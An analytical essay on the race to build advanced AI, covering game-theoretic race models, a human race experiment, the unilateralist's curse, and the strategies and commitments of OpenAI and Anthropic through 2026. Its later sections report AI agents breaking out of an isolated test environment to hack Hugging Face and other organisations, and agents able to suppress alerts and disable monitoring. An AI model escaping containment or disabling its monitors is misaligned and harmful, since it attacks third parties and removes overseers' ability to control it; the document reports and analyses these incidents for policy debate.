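*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

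A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When *μ* is 1, the most capable team possible, taking every precaution, ties with the least capable team taking none, as both score 0. When *μ* is much higher, a team gains little by skimping on precautions. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast corresponds to a high *μ* and Legg's to a low one.

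Suppose that there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety of 0.9. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.009. Against this, it wins about half the time, and its AI is then 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.005. The cut is worth making, and the other team has the same reason to make one. They stop when both reach a safety of 0.5, where a further cut would gain 0.005 and cost 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In general, the teams settle at

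*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

In the example, the first AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both chose complete safety. The race therefore leaves both teams worse off by their own standards, even though neither has made a mistake.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

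| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

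More surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2, because if it chose more, the second team could overtake it by taking more risks. Public rankings of AI companies could thus make a close race more dangerous. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues preferred to reduce enmity, for instance by sharing discoveries, and to encourage teams to merge.

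### One careful team among reckless ones

All the teams in this model want the same things, so the model needs a small change to describe a careful project. Suppose that a careful team chooses total safety whatever the others do, and that its rivals have full enmity. As before, *μ* is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability.

A rival with no competitor has no reason to skimp on safety, so it chooses total safety too. Once the careful team joins, the rival wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2. It does best by maximizing *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which gives a safety of about 0.82. If two rivals are already racing, the same method gives the results in the last two rows.

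| Who is in the race | Each rival's safety | Careful team's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 1.00 | | 0% |
| One rival and the careful team | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |
| Two rivals | 0.50 | | 50% |
| Two rivals and the careful team | 0.48 | 4% | 50% |

A careful team does the most harm when there is only one other project and its entry starts a race. If it joins a race that is already fierce, it makes its rivals only slightly less safe, but it also has little chance of winning, so the harm and the benefit almost exactly cancel. A careful team much more capable than its rivals would do better.

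The first row overstates the rival's caution. Advocates of building first worry about developers who don't believe in the danger and so would be careless even without a competitor. Such a developer has fewer precautions to drop when a careful project arrives, so the race effect on it is smaller.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast companies go, not how many precautions they take. Companies in the model hurry because arriving early improves their chance of becoming the market leader, and because they ignore the damage that a catastrophe they caused would do to their rivals' businesses. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies racing, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures are illustrative, because Gan chose the model's settings so that the three-company case would match a scenario by forecasters at the AI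 Futures Project. But they suggest that a third or fourth competitor can still raise the risk considerably if it behaves like the others.

Hurrying can also reduce safety even if every developer keeps all its precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that researchers in a race have less time to study AIs at each level of ability, so they know less about safety when they reach the next.

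### When rivals have little reason to hurry

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually compete by testing their drugs less. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, attributed this mainly to regulators, courts and customers, who make failures expensive. They argued that AI companies have similar but weaker incentives, because customers cannot easily judge how safe an AI is and much of the harm may fall on other people.

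Competition also does less damage when coming first is worth little. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they do better than the pioneer. A leader far ahead of its rivals also has less reason to trade safety for speed. Armstrong and colleagues found the same for teams that know every team's capability.

Even companies in a close race may cooperate on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this more likely if the companies trust one another and all gain a great deal from cooperating. It also helps if a company loses little when others fail to cooperate, if it gains little by cheating, and if everyone suffers badly when everyone cheats.

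Most of these conditions fail in the situation the build-first argument describes. If the first superintelligence decides the future, coming second may be worth nothing, and a company that cheats successfully never has to deal with the others again. Customers and courts also can't punish a company if its AI has killed everyone. Only the last condition clearly holds, since a catastrophe would be as bad for a company that cheats as for everyone else, but it restrains only developers who believe a catastrophe is likely.

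### An experiment with a race

Researchers led by The Anh Han developed a series of models in which teams choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. In the first, *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe teams risk a disaster that would harm them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that others find out about a team's unsafe work and refuse to buy its product.

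Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game. Their main analysis covered 338 online volunteers, mostly in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward one and a half steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last.

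In each round, players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and players who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk was highest for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half as high for one who had done so half the time. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. The table compares how often people chose Unsafe after the first round with what each player would earn, on average, if both made the same choice throughout.

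| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both are always Safe | Earnings if both are always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

People in the group with the highest risk chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always chose it could expect to earn only about an eighth as much as two who always chose Safe. Unsafe was tempting because, in a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. That player could expect about 99 units instead of 59.

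Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, they found that players tended to copy their opponents. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In another, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was much smaller and statistically uncertain.

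The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose Unsafe in some situations, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimate from a simpler version was slightly in the opposite direction.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment does not show how much more safely people would act without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a carelessly built AI could kill everybody. The experiment is better evidence about how recklessness might spread once a race has begun than about whether a careful project should start one.

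### Races between states

Governments may be harder to restrain than companies, because no authority stands above them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for a country that races to superintelligence. A rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, or everyone may lose control of the AI. They expect a race to leave less time and money for safety research. Secrecy would make public debate harder, and the United States and China would find it harder to cooperate on safety.

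An official who believes the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" thinks a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, which means an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues left such teams out of their model, but its logic suggests that they would take even greater risks than the teams in the examples above.

Even if an AI project is friendly to people in general, a rival state might not see it that way. A government that thought its enemy was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the enemy's data centres, however careful the engineers were. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear power over a program that still seemed harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

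Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to gain a healthy lead, so that it could use some of the extra time to make its AI safe. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead lets the leader be safer. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China accepts American dominance without going to war and the American government uses its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the present government would. Spies could also shorten the lead.

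Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They point out that neither China nor the United States has the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has allowed the sale of some advanced chips to China. This evidence is far from conclusive, since a country could hide a superintelligence program. But if they are right, American talk of a race could persuade China to start one. Developers who justify a careful project by the danger from China may therefore help start a race before they have built anything.

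### The race to the top

A careful project might instead make its rivals more careful, which supporters of such projects call a "race to the top". If customers and engineers prefer the company with the better safety record, its rivals have to match that record to keep them. The careful project can also show that a precaution costs less than its rivals feared, or give legislators a working example of a precaution they can make compulsory.

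In the formula, a race to the top means that *r′* is higher than *r*. If the careful project raised its rivals' chance of success from 20% to 25%, instead of lowering it to 15%, joining would be worth 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30, compared with 0.20 for staying out. Most of the gain would still come from the project's own victories, but even a project with almost no chance of winning would then have a reason to join.

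The theory and the experiment both give this idea some support. In the experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe if their opponent had just chosen it. In the adapted model, if one of two reckless teams commits to total safety, the other raises its safety from 0.50 to 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. But this is an argument for reforming a team that is already racing, because if the careful team stayed out, the other team would have nobody to race against.

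Several companies may adopt similar rules because they are all responding to the same accident or to a law they expect, so similar rules alone don't show that a race to the top is happening. Better evidence would be that rivals adopted a precaution soon after the careful project did, that people involved in the decision gave the project's example as their reason, and that companies outside its market were slower to follow.

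The rival would also have to give something up to take the precaution. A company that copies an inexpensive test or publishes a similar policy may be improving its reputation more than its safety. Delaying a profitable product because of a bad test result, when a competitor is about to release one, is much stronger evidence of care. The same standard applies to the careful project. If it drops its own rules when it falls behind, its rivals learn that the rules were never meant to hold under competition.

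Finally, observers would need to check whether better standards made everyone go faster. In Gan's model, more productive safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. But they speed up because the work has become less dangerous, and the risk falls only to 66%. Making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk to 54%. Holding every company to the same speed limit lowers it to 6%. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord could lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

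### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

A careful project also affects its rivals through what it publishes. When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in 2015, they planned to make its work available to everyone. An interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people could stop the occasional bad one, whereas nobody could resist a single all-powerful AI.

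Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and gives no thought to safety. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he has less to do. The hope was that Dr. Good would have an advantage because the best researchers would understand the danger and join him.

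Publishing can take away a careful project's lead. Suppose Dr. Good has discovered how to build a superintelligence and needs two more years to make it safe, while Dr. Amoral is three years behind. If Dr. Good keeps the discovery secret, he finishes a year ahead. If he publishes it, Dr. Amoral can build the machine at once. Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace of development.

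He accepted that openness would make more sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. Many developers would then have AIs of similar strength, and the main danger would be one of them gaining too much power. He also suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw several Dr. Amorals rushing ahead and hoped that open research would attract enough help to catch up.

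Gan reaches almost the opposite conclusion about publishing. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead of the others, so none would gain market share by hurrying. Each company's research would also move all of them forward. In Gan's model, each company then weighs the whole danger against the benefit of speed, and they slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly.

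The two arguments rest on different assumptions about the rivals. Gan's companies all know that they may cause a catastrophe and want to avoid it, but competition makes them hurry. Dr. Amoral hurries because he doesn't believe in the danger, so taking away the prize for coming first would not make him careful. Gan's result also requires everyone to publish everything at once, and it leaves out foreign rivals who can read the published work. A careful project that publishes alone gives away its discoveries without learning anything from its competitors.

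As a compromise, a project could publish its safety research and keep the rest secret. This might raise *r′* without helping rivals to build AI sooner, although safer methods can also tempt an impatient government to launch earlier. But the two kinds of research may be hard to separate. In his 2008 reply to Legg, Yudkowsky insisted that doing the right thing is not a module developers can add to an AI but the AI itself. If so, a project that taught Dr. Amoral how to make an AI friendly would also teach him a good deal about how to build one.

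## Who counts as the careful developer

In Alexander's story, everybody can tell Dr. Good from Dr. Amoral, but real developers all claim to be Dr. Good. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic while running companies that build it, and each can sincerely regard the other as the reckless one. Anyone who accepts the build-first argument still needs a way to tell which project is the careful one.

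Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty in 2001, while explaining why he did not want Congress to write his own theory of friendliness into law. Besides his practical objections, he objected on ethical grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process and stops working as soon as somebody else says the same thing. He was talking about regulation, but the remark applies at least as well to a private project to build a machine more powerful than any government.

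He also doubted that outsiders could recognise a careful project by inspecting its code. He compared a law requiring friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, or code divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do this anyway, and the rest will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing, with design features and test results as aids.

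Good intentions are not enough to make a developer careful. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky called them common and "cheap". He thought that what sets careful researchers apart is how well they understand that a single misstep could be fatal, and whether they can tell a strong assurance from a weak one. A researcher who is bad at telling them apart probably won't realize it.

### How sure a developer needs to be

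In the base example, the careful project estimates that its own AI has a 50% chance of turning out well and a rival's AI has a 20% chance. If each of five developers believes this about itself and the other four, at most one of them is right.

Suppose that a project either has the advantage it thinks it has or is no safer than its rivals, and let *q* be the chance that it has the advantage. The gain from sometimes replacing a less safe winner was 0.06, and the harm from making rivals less careful was 0.04. The project does the harm either way but brings the gain only if it is right about itself, so the advantage of joining is

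0.06*q* − 0.04

which is positive only if *q* is above two-thirds.

Sincere founders may easily fall short of that. Suppose a hundred groups consider starting an AI company, and ten of them would really be safer than the existing developers. Nine of those ten recognise this and go ahead. Eighteen of the other ninety wrongly believe they would be safer and go ahead too, so only nine of the 27 new companies are careful. If a founder knows only that his group believes it would be safer, *q* is one-third, and joining lowers the expected value by 0.02.

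### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group of equally careful developers has a problem if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. All of them want to do good. If most of them think publication is too dangerous but one disagrees, that one can publish anyway.

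Suppose that five developers have each built an AI that is in fact unsafe, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its AI safe. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

With twenty developers, it is 88%. To bring the figure for five developers back down to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2%. The developer that goes ahead is likely to be the one that has most overestimated its own safety, much as the winner of an auction for an oil field is often the bidder who most overestimated the oil.

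Developers can reduce the curse by considering what others have decided. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being safe before anyone judges it, and each of the five developers independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. If one judges it safe and the other four judge it unsafe, the chance that it is safe is about one in 730. The developers could also agree to follow the majority, which would be wrong only if at least three of the five were wrong. That happens less than 1% of the time.

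These figures depend on the developers' errors being independent. But developers who train their AIs in similar ways and run similar tests tend to miss the same faults. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong launch is 10% regardless of how many developers there are or whether they vote.

The unilateralist's curse applies better to launching a superintelligence than to founding a company, because a developer that enters a crowded race is not doing something everyone else has declined to do. But it applies more strongly to the first developer to enter the race, and to the first to spend heavily on each new method.

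### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email, which came out in a later lawsuit between the two men, is a short version of the build-first argument.

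OpenAI made the same case more politely in its public announcement that December. It wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. As a nonprofit, OpenAI would not need to make money for investors. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

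In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also allowed that another developer might be the careful one. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to be that institution. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in AIs close to human level, so safety researchers needed access to large models. This reason for building AI applies even if another developer gets there first. Anthropic acknowledged the danger that research done for the sake of safety would speed up the technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious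 researchers studying models far behind the leading ones.

Anthropic makes a more familiar argument in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, which calls the company's existence a calculated bet. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than leave that position to developers who care less about it. The constitution gives little argument that powerful AI is coming regardless.

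In his November essay, Amodei says his strategy aims for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He claims that the strategy has made the total risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. But he also says that it works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead speeds up the field. In practice, a company that wants to lead by example will try to stay ahead, just as a company that wants to win would.

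Each of these companies was meant as a correction to the one before. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted Altman's control of OpenAI. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence. Each new company also became a competitor that later founders worried about. If each new company cut the other developers' chance of success by a quarter, as in the base example, three would cut it from 20% to about 8%.

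The companies disagree about what carefulness is. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have argued that the future will be safer if power is widely spread and society as a whole learns to withstand the damage AI can do. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes them comparing AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. Amodei puts more weight on what developers do before release and on keeping the technology from authoritarian states. Developers who hold one view can sincerely believe that those who hold the other are careless.

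### The charge of acceleration

Critics within the AI safety community say that people who joined AI companies to make AI safe have greatly sped up its development. Their main evidence predates Anthropic. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the language models behind ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, he argued that the company should make its model bigger as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that it would have a lead and time to use it well. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the most powerful chips then available. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand at once, but some colleagues preferred to increase the number more gradually.

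OpenAI did not use the lead as he had intended. It opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020 and soon turned it into a commercial product with Microsoft. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models partly because of GPT-3, and that Google and Chinese investors committed fully only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised even $1 billion for the technology without clearly explaining what it would be used for.

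If this is right, the inevitability premise was partly self-fulfilling. Researchers who thought somebody would soon build very large language models built them, and their success convinced everybody else. The critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Nobody can test that guess, and Google had already invented the basic design all these models use. But the episode resembles the unilateralist's curse more closely than Anthropic's founding does, since other companies could have afforded the same step but had not taken it.

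A serious defence of going early is that waiting would have added to the computing overhang that worried Muehlhauser and Bostrom, making the eventual jump in ability more sudden. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real, and guesses that avoiding the overhang did more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that buying chips early uses up the existing overhang but also leads manufacturers to make more chips, which creates a new one.

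Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI's abilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said that the model did push the frontier. Some employees say that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment. Outsiders cannot settle who is right because the conversations were private, which is a good reason to give little weight to private assurances.

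In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Later versions left this promise out, and the published list of changes did not mention the removal. The company had also promised to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in October 2024. In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model that required a higher security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by some of its own employees.

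Critics also point to agreements that barred some departing employees from criticising Anthropic and from revealing the agreements themselves. The company dropped the practice in July 2024, after a critic made it public. Critics add that Anthropic's lobbying has contradicted Amodei's speeches. He told the Senate in 2023 that tests and audits should be compulsory. A year later, Anthropic asked California's legislators to let the state punish companies for causing a catastrophe but not for careless preparation beforehand.

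Several of these criticisms would matter less if somebody independent could overrule the company's leaders. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors and is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic's critics doubt that the trust has enough information or power, and think employees should treat Anthropic as an ordinary AI company unless its governance becomes much stronger. They generally concede that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but reply that "less reckless" is still reckless, which was also Yudkowsky's point about not being graded on a curve.

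### The case for working there

Some of Anthropic's defenders share much of this pessimism. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined the company in late 2025 to work on Claude's character, wrote at the time that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence at an acceptable level of risk. He joined because he thought he could do useful work there, and that the work could be worth doing even if a wiser civilisation would not build such machines this way. His argument is about what one more employee can add, so someone could accept it and still regret that the company exists.

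Holden Karnofsky, who once put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Singularity Institute built a superintelligence, now also works at Anthropic. His move is less of a reversal than it seems, because he objected in 2012 to a plan that nobody could test or correct along the way, and a company that sells AI to millions of people gets corrections constantly. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that a company at the frontier can work out which safety measures are cheap and practical enough for its competitors to copy. He also doubted that the race is mainly a failure of coordination, because many of the people in it want to go fast. If so, one company's withdrawal would slow the others very little. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which gives him a personal stake in the question but does not make his argument wrong.

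Dario Amodei answers the complaint about lobbying in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He says that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous but not how, and that laws written too early could have imposed useless duties while missing the real risks. He says this happened with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. Requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the effort, while the rules omitted some of the biggest risks. This is also a reason to revise such rules, but not to leave a change off the list of changes.

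Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding law. He wants AI regulated as strictly as aircraft, with outside testers checking models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Governments could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He adds that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to governments or to companies, and that AI companies need more checks on their leaders than other businesses do.

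A sceptic can say that a rich company supports regulation once it can afford to comply and its smaller competitors cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to gain control of its regulators. Two of Amodei's later proposals fit this theory badly, because a company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he wants companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

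The accusation from the other side is harder to answer because it does not depend on bad faith. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, believes that Anthropic's leaders are sincerely worried. He quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that its staff are sincere but says that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". On this view, Anthropic's good reputation contributes to the harm because it gives other developers an excuse, and real care on the company's part makes that excuse stronger. Rob Miles, Shapira's debate opponent, thought Anthropic well placed to handle the safety problem, but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

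### What the developers did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of the supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's later complaint. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause its own training.

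Other companies turned out to have had similar failures, and how each one came to light says something about the developer. The timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives these cases:

| Developer | What its AI did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it on 21 July, a week after Hugging Face had detected an intrusion |
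| Anthropic | Hacked three organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| Google | Hacked three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |

Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them, as a careful developer would. But it did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when it must have expected questions, and its care had not prevented the attacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the entire internet.

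OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. The company said it had to balance what the model could do against unauthorised behaviour. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes an earlier statement in which Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

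The July pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept delays when something goes wrong. It is weaker evidence of foresight, since the AI had already got out. Holding back a new product is more convincing, because it costs money and gives competitors a chance to get ahead.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety and had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every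 major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

No court has ruled on the allegations. The suit may also discourage developers from looking for failures and disclosing them. Bonta said that the attack was only one of 80 known incidents, but OpenAI itself had told his office about these cases, in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A developer that never looked for such cases would have had none to report. Courts and legislators who want honest reporting will have to treat hidden failures much more severely than disclosed ones. The state's requests that OpenAI give up profits and change its practices matter far more than the penalty it seeks, which is only $2,500 per violation from each defendant,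 or $200,000 each if every incident counted once.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came as the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

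The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though six weeks sounds like a real sacrifice when American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic is continuing its other research during the pause, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic is also trying a rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days. If it kept to this while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects full automation of that research to come about two weeks later. Making every developer wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to do, would delay it by about two months.

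The small figure is a fair criticism of the delay as a way of slowing AI down, but it is less damaging to Amodei's stated purpose of improving security and alignment before training a more powerful model. Six weeks of work by a hundred extra people could be useful even if the rest of the field hardly slows. However, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the work was useful.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough. Its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The newsletter accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That makes the prospectus better evidence than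 the essay, although the prospectus received much less attention.

Investors did not treat the delay as a heavy cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the same report. At that rate, the company makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. A better example of sacrifice may be Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei believes the company gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so.

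### Commitments that outsiders could check

A commitment helps outsiders identify a careful developer only if a careful developer is much more likely to keep it than one that only claims to be careful. Outsiders learn almost nothing from a published safety policy, because nearly any company can publish one. In the earlier example, one in three companies that think they are careful really is. If all the careful companies publish a policy and so do 90% of the others, a company with a policy has a 36% chance of being careful, up from 33%.

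Suppose instead that a company delays a profitable product after a bad test result, and that 80% of careful companies would do this but only 20% of the others. The chance that the company is careful then rises to 67%, about the level at which joining the race breaks even. If it also gives outside evaluators unrestricted access, which 90% of careful companies would accept and 30% of the others, the chance rises to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why two commitments that require sacrifice can be stronger evidence of care than many written policies.

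The most useful commitments have something in common: the developer cannot decide alone whether it has kept them.

| Commitment | What outsiders would need to see | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if a model fails a named test | The test in advance, the result, and somebody independent deciding when work resumes | Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused, but each decided when to restart |
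| Admit outside evaluators | Evaluators who can see what employees see and publish without permission | Both companies have promised employee-like access |
| Change safety rules openly | Notice before a change, with reasons | Anthropic has dropped some commitments without announcing it |
| Accept binding law | Support for specific bills that would allow penalties before a catastrophe | Amodei supports compulsory tests and a power to block models |
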